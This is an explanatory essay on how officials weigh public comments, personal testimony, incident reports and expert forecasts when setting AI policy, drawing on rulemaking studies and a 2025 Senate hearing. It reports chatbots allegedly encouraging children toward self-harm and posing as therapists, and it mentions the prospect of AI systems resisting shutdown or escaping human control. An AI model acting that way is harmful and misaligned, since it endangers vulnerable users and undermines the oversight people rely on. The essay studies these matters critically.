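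Sorting comments into a few broad themes also favours groups that concentrate on one concern. *DOCKET* found that costs and jobs made up 63% of the main concerns in industry's comments, and legal authority made up 67% of those in law firms' comments. Individuals' concerns were more varied, with 35% about the environment, 20% about public health, 12% about fairness, 7% about economics and the rest scattered across other topics. Part of this difference arises because the groups comment on different rules, but a little under half of it remained when the researchers compared groups within the same docket. In a bar chart of themes, industry's concerns would form one tall bar and individuals' concerns several short ones.

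Officials also have to choose what to count. Suppose that each brief and each expert paper in the invented docket makes ten separate points, while the campaign letter and each personal account make one. If officials count points instead of comments, compliance costs account for 69% of the total. One gas industry comment in Holm and Goodwin's study ran to 43 pages, long enough to make many points. All of this can happen even when every label is accurate, and an LLM might add mistakes.

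### Writing the response

Officials who draft the response to comments on a US rule know who is likely to check it. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* observes that groups able to challenge a rule in court, such as industry and large environmental organizations, often write long comments. Because these groups can sue, an agency has the most reason to answer their comments well.

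Holm and Goodwin think recent court decisions will make this worse. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Holm and Goodwin expect industry to respond by putting more inventive legal theories in its comments to use later in court. They also expect *Ohio v. EPA* to encourage "fishing expeditions", in which commenters raise every technical issue they can think of in the hope that the agency fails to answer one. These are predictions, and the comments they studied all either predate both decisions or concern rules already under way.

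*DOCKET* linked about 18% of all comments to an agency response, but it linked between 27% and 87% of groups of similar comments, depending on the agency. The gap suggests that agencies answer large campaigns less often than other comments. This evidence is weak because *DOCKET* matched responses only to claims from representative comments, which alone could lower the 18% figure.

A request for information carries no duty to respond, so officials who summarize the replies are free to give 600 accounts of harm to children as much space as 450 company briefs.

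### Too little filtering can also help the rich

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) argues that administrative law has too few filters. She defines information capture as the use of excessive information, and the cost of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulation. The law sets no limit on what participants may send and requires agencies to consider all of it, so well-funded groups can keep adding letters, meetings, technical comments and petitions. Each addition makes the rulemaking more expensive to follow, until poorer groups can no longer afford to take part. The agency then loses the people who would have told it which material was irrelevant or wrong, and the outcome tilts toward the groups that remain.

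Wagner argues that dominant groups can gain an advantage without trying to manipulate anyone, even when officials are determined to resist pressure. A company may answer every question thoroughly and in good faith, and still overwhelm its opponents with the volume of material.

The invented docket shows how sorting could favour well-resourced groups even if deduplication is the only filter. Suppose company briefs average 20 pages, expert papers average 40, and every other comment is one page. The file then has 12,501 pages, and companies wrote 72% of them. An official who read every page with equal care would spend most of their time reading about compliance costs.

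*DOCKET* presents its figures on costs and legal authority as large-scale confirmation of Wagner's theory. The figures fit Wagner's account of who takes part, but they don't test the main claim, because a company can focus on costs in a two-page letter. Showing information capture would require evidence that opponents dropped out, or that officials gave in, because there was too much material to handle.

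Wagner's examples come mainly from pollution rules, and the theory applies best to issues that are technical and hard to explain to donors and journalists. Some AI issues fit this description, such as how to test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Harm to children from chatbots does not, because parents and reporters understand the problem immediately. If Wagner is right, companies should have a larger advantage on issues like cyberattack testing than on issues like child safety.

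Wagner proposes requiring participants to condense their material before submitting it, having courts defer more to agencies when a balanced range of groups has taken part, and appointing advocates for unrepresented groups. A page limit is a simple version of the first proposal.

### Are the filters justified?

Agencies have good reasons to filter comments. They need usable facts, and discarding 7,999 of 8,000 identical letters loses none. Courts also judge a rule by the agency's reasons rather than by how many commenters supported it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Broadening Public Engagement in the Federal Regulatory Process* argues that, because statutes and judicial review constrain rulemaking, the most useful feedback often concerns economic, scientific and technical issues.

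Staff time is short as well. At five minutes each, the 10,000 invented comments would occupy one person for about 21 working weeks.

One weakness in the argument from usable facts is that regulated companies, as Rossi and Stack point out, have a strong incentive to supply facts that favour them. If most of the usable information comes from one side, an agency can get a lopsided picture even after confirming that every figure is accurate. Rossi and Stack propose that agencies name the groups they expect to hear from at the start and report at the end whether those groups took part.

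The argument from the courts barely applies to a list of AI priorities. Officials still lack time, but that justifies reading fewer comments, not dropping a whole category of them. If they can't read 1,500 personal accounts, they could read a random sample of 150, which would take about 12 hours at the same pace and would still include accounts of both lost jobs and harm to children.

It is unknown whether the choice of filter changes what governments decide. No published study appears to have sorted one docket by two methods and followed the effect through to a decision. The invented docket shows only by arithmetic that changing the filter can reverse a ranking. It would take further evidence to show that officials follow such rankings, and an agency that has already made up its mind may ignore them.

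Fan and Yao come closest to testing this. In the EPA rules they studied, about a third of the comments that addressed a specific obligation belonged to groups of near-identical letters. When they counted each group once, obligations that drew many comments were still at least 17 percentage points more likely to change than the rest. Their main result therefore does not depend on how researchers count form letters, but EPA staff may have counted them differently, or not at all.

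## What can personal accounts of harm show?

Officials have to decide what a personal account is evidence of. Suppose a father writes that a chatbot encouraged his son to hurt himself, and attaches the chat log. If the log is genuine, it proves that the chatbot can produce such messages. It also shows what led to them and whether the chatbot ever suggested finding help. The father may also know about failures in existing protections that the company doesn't, such as that the phone's parental controls had no effect on the app.

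Like any comment from someone who chose to write in, his letter can't show how common the problem is. It also can't show what would have happened to his son without the chatbot.

### What people learn from living with a problem

In *Knowledge in the People*, Farina, Epstein and colleagues (2012) use the term "situated knowledge" for what people know about a rule's likely effects because they live or work in the setting it would change. They studied comments on Regulation Room, a Cornell University website where the public could discuss real draft rules with moderators' help. Depending on the rule, 64% to 98% of commenters had never taken part in a federal rulemaking. When moderators asked for reasons and facts, most people answered with stories.

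Some of the stories revealed disagreement within a group that officials had treated as united. Organizations for disabled travelers strongly supported a plan to make airport check-in kiosks accessible, but one visually impaired traveler objected that more kiosks would mean fewer ticket agents, who arranged help getting to the gate.

Other stories revealed causes that were missing from the draft rule. The Department of Transportation wanted truckers to replace paper logs with electronic recorders, which would make it harder to hide illegal driving hours. One driver described spending 13 hours at a loading dock, unable to sleep because the truck shook with every pallet, with a delivery due ten hours later. The draft did not discuss how such delays push drivers to break the limits. *The Value of Words* (Epstein, Heidt and Farina, 2014) gives a similar example from a rule on long airport delays.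 A pilot explained that crews could lose pay by returning to the gate, which gave them a reason to keep passengers waiting on the tarmac.

Drivers also described side effects. One driver trying out an electronic log ran out of legal hours 16 miles from home and had to wait on an exit ramp for ten hours. He also recalled a dispatcher waking him at 2:30 a.m. because the system showed his rest period was over. Other comments were about fairness. Drivers with clean records resented a device that the government had previously required only for serious offenders, and one compared it to an ankle bracelet.

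Farina and colleagues accept that officials would have to judge whether such stories are true and typical. They suggest asking whether an account is consistent, fits what officials already know and resembles other commenters' accounts. These checks are sensible but weak, because a made-up story can be consistent and plausible, and people on a public forum read one another's comments before writing their own.

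Companies tell stories too. Werner Enterprises, a large trucking firm, supported the recorders, citing nearly 13 years' experience with a similar system. It offered no hard data and conceded that it had never claimed a significant reduction in accidents. Farina and colleagues think insiders don't recognize such passages as stories because companies write them in the expected style. Officials should ask the same questions about Werner's experience as about a lone trucker's.

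Epstein and colleagues argue that some stories show officials where to collect ordinary data. This is roughly what happened when truckers complained of harassment involving electronic logging devices. The federal trucking safety agency, FMCSA, asked drivers about their experiences of harassment in 2011 and held two listening sessions in 2012, according to its final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). It then surveyed drivers and trucking companies. One aim, according to a 2014 FMCSA notice with the same title, was to find out whether these experiences happened regularly, meaning at least once or twice a month. The final rule banned companies from using the devices to harass drivers and required a mute function so that messages would not wake a driver in the sleeper berth.

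Drivers' stories were only part of the reason the agency addressed harassment. Congress had said in 1988 that monitoring devices must not be used to harass drivers, and in 2011 a court struck down an earlier rule on recorders because the agency had not dealt with harassment. But the law did not define harassment, and drivers could describe what it looked like.

### Parents before the US Senate

On September 16, 2025, three parents testified to a Senate subcommittee about chatbots and their children. Their testimony is a prominent example of personal accounts entering the debate over AI policy, though it was not a consultation, because the subcommittee chose the witnesses.

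The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), includes testimony from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide. Garcia said chatbots on Character.AI had engaged him in sexual role play and claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. A mother who testified as Jane Doe said that her son, who has autism, began to harm himself after using the same platform and now lives in a treatment center. According to Doe, a chatbot told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) told the senators that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching" his 16-year-old son, Adam, towards suicide.

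The parents testified under oath, and much of what they described can be checked against chat logs. Matching logs would establish that widely available chatbots sent dangerous messages to children. Doe's account also contains the kind of situated knowledge that Farina and colleagues describe. Her family had set screen time limits and parental controls, and the app store had rated the app suitable for ages 12 and up. When she sued, the company argued that her son had accepted a contract at 15 that sent disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Officials would not have learned any of this from testing the chatbot alone.

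It is much harder to establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot, and ten in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide in a typical year. About 100 of the users would die by suicide that year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would probably have discussed their distress with it, and their parents would find the conversations afterwards. A log full of encouragement makes a causal role much more plausible than a log that only mentions distress, but it can't show what the child would have done otherwise. Officials can act without settling that question, because a product that encourages a child to self-harm has a serious fault whether or not the encouragement was decisive.

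All three families were suing AI companies, so they had a stake in how the senators saw the events. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) notes that Raine had made similar claims in a lawsuit a few weeks earlier. The companies declined to attend, so the senators did not hear their side, according to FOX 13 News' *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*.

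OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which fits the parents' descriptions of harm that built up over months. In October, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's around 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate indicates the scale of distress among users, which the testimony could not, but it doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harms.

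Independent safety tests could help to fill the gap. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) told senators after the hearing that platforms' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for outside safety testing. Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology, runs such tests. If companies can deter testers, officials will depend more heavily on the families of people who have already been hurt.

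It is hard to say how much the testimony changed. Senator Richard Durbin used the hearing to promote the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies for harm caused by their systems. Six weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had attended the hearing, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

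OpenAI promised new protections for teenagers just before the hearing, so the testimony can't have prompted them, although the lawsuits or the approaching hearing may have. NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI said they were working to make their chatbots safer. Raine's *Questions for the Record* (2025) later cited a Washington Post columnist who had bypassed ChatGPT's new parental controls within minutes.

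### What incident databases collect

Several organizations collect reports of AI harms. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone report events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Most of its material comes from news stories, and its editors group stories about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

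These databases show what kinds of harm have occurred and help readers find similar cases. Their counts are a poor guide to frequency because they largely reflect what journalists cover. A death linked to a famous chatbot attracts many reporters, while a small company's faulty software in a country with few English-language newspapers may attract none. People also can't report a harm they don't know about. For example, an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm usually receives the same email as other rejected applicants, and so may never learn of the error.

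A rising count is equally hard to interpret, since it could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that more journalists write about it. Officials also need to check whether several reports repeat the same account. Raine's allegations, for example, could appear in Senate testimony, a lawsuit, dozens of news stories and an incident database, all based on the same family and chat logs.

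### Searching complaints for a signal

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and staff receive too many reports to study each one closely. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes how regulators look for drugs with an unusually high share of reports about one side effect.

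One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. An AI regulator could use it to compare complaints about one chatbot with complaints about all the others, as in this invented example.

| | Mention self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 30 | d = 970 | 1,000 |

The formula is:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

For Chatbot X, 40 of 200 complaints mention self-harm, a share of 0.20. For the other chatbots, the share is 30 of 1,000, or 0.03. The ratio is 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7. If mentions of self-harm were unrelated to which chatbot the complaint was about, the ratio should be close to 1.

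A ratio based on very few reports can be high by chance. Regulators therefore often look at the lower end of a confidence interval, a range that allows for random variation. For Chatbot X, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is about 4.3. If only one of five complaints had mentioned self-harm, the ratio would still be 6.7, but the lower end would fall to about 1.1.

A high ratio is a reason to investigate. Staff at a drug regulator would read the individual reports more closely and might then search other data. An AI regulator could remove duplicates, ask the 40 people for their chat logs, test the chatbot and require the company to report how often its safety systems detect such conversations.

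The method has a good record with drugs. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports a study in which a statistical search of the European database could have detected a problem earlier than routine monitoring in about 54% of cases involving a clinically important side effect. The European Medicines Agency also notes that these ratios correlate with the relative risks measured in epidemiological studies.

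Even so, a ratio of 6.7 does not mean that Chatbot X is 6.7 times as dangerous. The formula doesn't account for how many people use each chatbot or how many of them are harmed. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to danger. If the company fixed a billing fault and 120 of the other complaints disappeared, 40 of the remaining 80 would mention self-harm and the ratio would jump to 16.7, although the chatbot would be as dangerous as before.

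Publicity can have a similar effect. If a televised hearing about Chatbot X prompts 60 more people to report self-harm that happened months ago, the ratio rises to 12.8. Publicity that increases every kind of complaint about the chatbot by the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged. Attention to a competitor can hide a problem. If news coverage produced 170 more self-harm complaints about another chatbot, the ratio for Chatbot X would fall to about 1.2, and a regulator might overlook the problem. Comparing the ratio before and after a major news story would help detect both effects.

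AI regulators would also have to do some groundwork that drug regulators have already done. Medical reports use a standard list of terms for side effects, while people describe chatbot harms in their own words. A drug's ingredients usually stay the same, but a company may change a chatbot's underlying model several times a year without changing the product's name.

### Harms that have no witnesses yet

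Nobody can testify to a harm that has not happened, and for AI this is the most important limit of personal accounts. Some researchers fear that AI systems will help terrorists make biological weapons or will escape human control. A docket can contain expert papers about these dangers but no accounts from victims. An official who ranked risks by the number of personal accounts would therefore put these dangers at the bottom, however likely or severe they were.

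For many harms, waiting for personal accounts only delays action. The first parents to report a dangerous chatbot can still protect other people's children. But if the first case could kill millions of people, waiting would defeat the purpose of setting priorities.

Experience can support some predictions. The visually impaired traveler who expected kiosks to replace ticket agents pointed to the effects of cash machines and self-service checkouts elsewhere. These predictions become less reliable the less the future resembles what the person has seen. For the most extreme AI risks, the nearest thing to a witness is someone who has watched a system behave dangerously in a test. Most of these people work for AI companies or specialist testers, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from responding to a public consultation.

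In medicine, governments address the same limit by requiring trials before a drug goes on sale and relying on voluntary reports only for what the trials miss. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* notes that all five witnesses at the Senate hearing wanted some form of mandatory safety testing for chatbots. The parents among them could testify only about past harm, but they asked for a system that would prevent more of it.

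Many critics have the opposite worry, that governments will prioritize speculative risks and neglect people whom AI is already harming. In March 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harms of systems already in use.

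This objection identifies a real imbalance, though it doesn't show that future risks are small. A person who has suffered a harm can correct an official who misunderstands it. Nobody can do that for a harm that exists only in forecasts, so experts and companies have more freedom to describe it in ways that suit them. But present victims don't always get a hearing. The three families at the Senate had lawyers, chat logs and an invitation, which a person who has lost work or benefits because of a faulty algorithm may not have.

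Officials can be equally demanding about evidence for present and future harms, however much weight they give each. If they ask a grieving parent for a chat log, they should also ask a forecaster for the assumptions behind the forecast and any test results that support them.

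## How should expert submissions be weighed?

An official who receives an expert paper on AI-assisted cyberattacks usually can't rerun its tests, and may be tempted to trust it because its author works at a university or lists a hundred references. Governments that invite expert papers directly, as Canada did through the task force for its AI strategy, have the same problem.

### Who cites what

References are at least easy to count. Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and chose 40 dockets from ten agencies. All were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report. After removing comments under two pages, near-copies and extra attachments, the researchers had 2,664 comments.

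The researchers marked the citations in about 100 comments by hand and then had an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract citations from the whole set. In the hand-marked comments, the LLM found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four in five of the citations it returned were correct. Simple rules, such as checking for a web address that ends in .gov, sorted most of the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. A second LLM, Claude Opus 5, looked up sources that the rules could not classify. The researchers checked 623 of its most confident answers and found three mistakes.

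Of the 26,540 citations, 54% were to websites, including news stories and company blogs, and 20% were to research articles. Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for length when comparing commenters.

| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business | Approximate number in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
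| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups are too uncertain to rank them. Universities' lead over businesses comes mostly from research articles, which universities cited 7.84 times as often. According to the abstract, universities also cited more legal sources, but in the paper's tables they are about level with businesses. Trade associations, which typically represent companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

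The model behind this breakdown includes all 2,664 comments but only 26 of the 40 dockets, apparently because some dockets had no comments left after filtering.

### Do comments let companies capture AI policy?

Some critics argue that AI companies can capture their regulators because the companies know more about the technology. If companies did this mainly through comments, their comments should be unusually rich in technical evidence. Tran and colleagues found the opposite, and conclude that comments alone offer little support for this argument. They also think companies' sparse citations are inconsistent with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

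The study is weaker evidence against Wagner's theory of information capture, which is about the volume of material. Tran and colleagues held length constant and removed extra attachments, so they excluded much of the volume that worries Wagner. Suppose a company sends 60 pages with 30 citations and a university sends 10 pages with 12. The university cites more per page, but the official has six times as much to read from the company.

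Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, where they have an enormous advantage, according to Tran and colleagues. A company that can explain its position to officials in person has less need to cite sources in a letter.

A citation count does not measure quality either. Tran and colleagues did not examine why commenters cited each source, so a study that a commenter misdescribed counts as much as one that proves the commenter's point. Their figure for individuals covers only those who wrote at least two pages. A long reference list can also be one-sided. Tran and colleagues cite research which found that, of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks, only 5% were cited on both sides of the party divide.

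### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to a favored policy, and honest brokers, who widen the range of options. The names are a little unfair, since an advocate can also be honest and a broker can be wrong. If a government asked how to protect children from chatbots, an issue advocate might argue for a minimum age of 18 and cite six studies that support it. An honest broker would describe age limits, parental controls and mandatory testing, with the evidence for and against each.

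Tran and colleagues class businesses as issue advocates because they cited less evidence and relied mostly on websites. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because those groups cited a lot of every type of evidence. This classification is the weakest part of the paper, because a campaign group can cite court cases, government reports and research that all favor the same policy, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't record which options a comment endorsed. Officials can tell honest brokers from issue advocates by checking whether a submission describes any option its author opposes fairly enough that a supporter of that option would recognize it.

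The self-citation figures suggest that these roles belong to particular organizations, not to whole sectors. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations, meaning citations to work by the commenter's own organization. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

In Tran and colleagues' table, about 40% of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, although they write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. The university figure may exaggerate the problem, because a professor who cites a stranger in another department counts as citing the same organization. Citing one's own work is also reasonable when nobody else has run the test, though officials should then look for someone who can repeat it.

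### Why experts disagree

Even experts without an obvious agenda give officials very different answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey framed this question.

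Experts seem to disagree more about how AI will behave than about what would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, attributes most of the disagreement to different forecasts and views of cause and effect. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but an earlier project in which opposing experts debated for months also suggested this, and their views converged little. Two experts may agree that losing control of AI would be terrible but disagree about whether an AI system would resist being switched off. If officials identify the step in the argument where experts disagree, they can look for evidence about it.

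Experts also differ in how much they know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about safety arguments may make experts worry, or worried experts may be more likely to learn about them.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts about AI came from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts. An expert who submits a single number without a range omits that uncertainty.

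Past accuracy offers little help in choosing between camps. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered only three years, so they can't show who is right about the rest of the century.

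### Conflicts of interest and old evidence

The people who know most about advanced AI often work for the companies that build it. In July 2026, 1,386 of these employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Unlike outsiders, they can see how close their companies are to automating AI research.

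A financial stake in AI could bias experts in either direction. A slowdown might cost them money, which makes their calls for a slowdown more credible. But rules that slow everyone down might also protect the leading companies from newer rivals, and a warning about how powerful AI will become can also serve as advertising. Officials therefore can't determine how credible these experts are by working out who benefits.

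A university affiliation doesn't guarantee independence, because AI companies fund academic research and control much of the data and computing power it needs. Officials therefore have to check who funded each study. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or weren't peer reviewed.

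Expert evidence on AI also goes out of date quickly. In a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks (Tech Brew, 2025). They answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had arrived. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey about AI and national security, closed before any of the recent incidents involving loss of control of advanced models, according to its lead author. She was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

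A submission's age matters more for some of its claims than for others. A count of fraud cases in 2023 remains accurate for that year, but a claim that AI can't do something may be out of date once the next model is released.

Waiting for peer review would make the problem worse. Preprints, which researchers post before review, made up 41.9% of the research citations that Tran and colleagues found. Of those preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities, although the business figure comes from only 117 citations. Officials can use a preprint while asking an outside specialist to review it.

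### Asking experts the same question

Experts who respond to a consultation are self-selected and often answer different questions. In structured expert elicitation, organizers choose a panel and ask every member the same questions under fixed rules. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer.

Each expert first makes estimates alone and gives reasons. The organizers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. Working alone first stops the panel from following whoever speaks first, and anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. Sharing reasons also exposes misunderstandings, such as two experts defining "attack" differently.

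*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses that needed 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and reasons for each estimate. With at least two rounds of estimates, the work takes weeks or months.

Suitable experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people know both a field such as biological weapons and how AI is developing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that panels on biological risks include weapons and biodefense specialists as well as biosecurity experts. These panels have no equivalent of the decades of incident records that cybersecurity panels can use, so they have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

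Some researchers use LLMs in place of human experts, which is much cheaper. The workshop participants considered this promising because the LLMs' estimates had correlated well with human experts' estimates. But LLMs learn partly from what human experts write, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the experts are right.

### The latest panel on AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than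 a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a comparable scale.

The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic safeguards |
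|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition to develop AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new safeguards, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. The intervals in the table overlap so much that the ranking of these five risks is unreliable.

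Other experts give far lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. This figure is lower mainly because it covers only catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people.

Definitions don't explain all of the difference, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that also asked about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths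 was 20,000 times as high.

Part of the remaining gap may exist because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If five experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is nearly 14%.

The money threshold may also have raised the Delphi figures. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025, and five such years would total more than $100 billion. A panelist who added up losses this way could reach "catastrophic" without imagining anything unprecedented. Damage to democracy and privacy counted too, and experts may have disagreed about how much of it was equivalent to a million deaths.

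Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or analysis.

Every expert, whatever their specialty, chose the three risks that concerned them most, which partly avoids the problem of specialists rating their own subjects. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The first two ranked near the top by both concern and severity, so their high ranking is a safer conclusion than any of the percentages. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

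### Testing a single claim

Most consultations lack the resources for a Delphi study, and officials still have to judge individual claims. They can ask who produced the evidence, what they stand to gain, when they collected it and whether anyone else can check it. The table applies these questions to an invented company's claim that its chatbot responds safely to 99% of messages about self-harm, and to the Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities.

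| Question | Chatbot claim (invented) | Delphi estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff tested 1,000 messages that they had written | Average of specialists' judgments |
| Independence | The company sells the chatbot | A bank paid for the study; some panelists may work for groups with a stake in AI policy |
| Date | March, two versions of the chatbot ago | September to November 2025 |
| Can others check it? | Only if the company releases the messages | The data are public, but nobody can check the forecast until 2030 |

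A number without reasons does badly on this test, however well informed its author is. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that people who offer such figures are making them up. That criticism is too harsh if the person giving the number can list the steps behind it and name evidence that would change it, because critics can then challenge each step.

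Officials should usually give the most weight to whether others can check a claim, because checking can make up for a poor answer to the other questions. If the company released its 1,000 messages, a children's charity could try them on the current chatbot. If the company had picked easy messages, the charity would see that and could add harder ones. If the company has a good reason to keep its tests secret, it could let a government testing body run them in confidence. If it refuses both, officials should treat the 99% figure as the company's opinion of its own product.

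## How much should organized campaigns count?

In the invented docket, 8,000 people sent the same letter about chatbots and children, and the subject's rank depended on whether officials counted the letters as one comment or 8,000. To choose, officials need to know who organized the campaign and what they themselves hope to learn from the letters.

### Who runs the campaigns

In the dissertation *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord (2021) traced millions of comments to the organizations behind them. One chapter, *Public Pressure*, covers about 58 million comments on US federal rules from 2005 to 2020. Judge-Lord used software to find ten-word phrases shared by at least 100 comments, then worked with research assistants to identify the organizations that had supplied the wording.

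Campaigns targeted only 816 of more than 42,000 dockets, but those dockets received 99% of the comments. Ten organizations, nine of them environmental groups, mobilized 44% of all comments. The top 100 organizations mobilized more than 80% according to the chapter's abstract, but 75% according to its results section.

Most of these organizations were public interest groups, which mainly promoted an idea of the public good rather than their members' financial interests. Judge-Lord's team classified 244 campaigns by hand and found that public interest coalitions led 183 of them, or 75%. (The text gives 67%, which is their share of all the coalitions in the sample, including those that ran no campaign.) Public interest campaigns averaged about 205,000 comments, compared with about 50,000 for campaigns led by businesses and other private interests. The split was similar among campaigns aimed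 at the EPA, where industry sponsored 198 of 691, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

Judge-Lord argues that businesses rarely run campaigns because they already do well when few people are watching. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main association, commented on 399 rules but put its name to only three campaigns. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, commented on 591 rules and ran 110 campaigns.

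Some businesses run "astroturf" campaigns, which use deception to create an appearance of public support. The American Petroleum Institute paid for the websites of two groups that sent the government hundreds of thousands of form letters about offshore drilling. Most of the signers appeared in both groups' letters, and each group submitted many signatures twice. The payday lender Axcess Financial had shop staff collect customers' comments opposing a rule on short-term loans. One customer wanted to keep receiving loans to have time to start paying them back, which is the kind of repeat borrowing the rule was meant to reduce.

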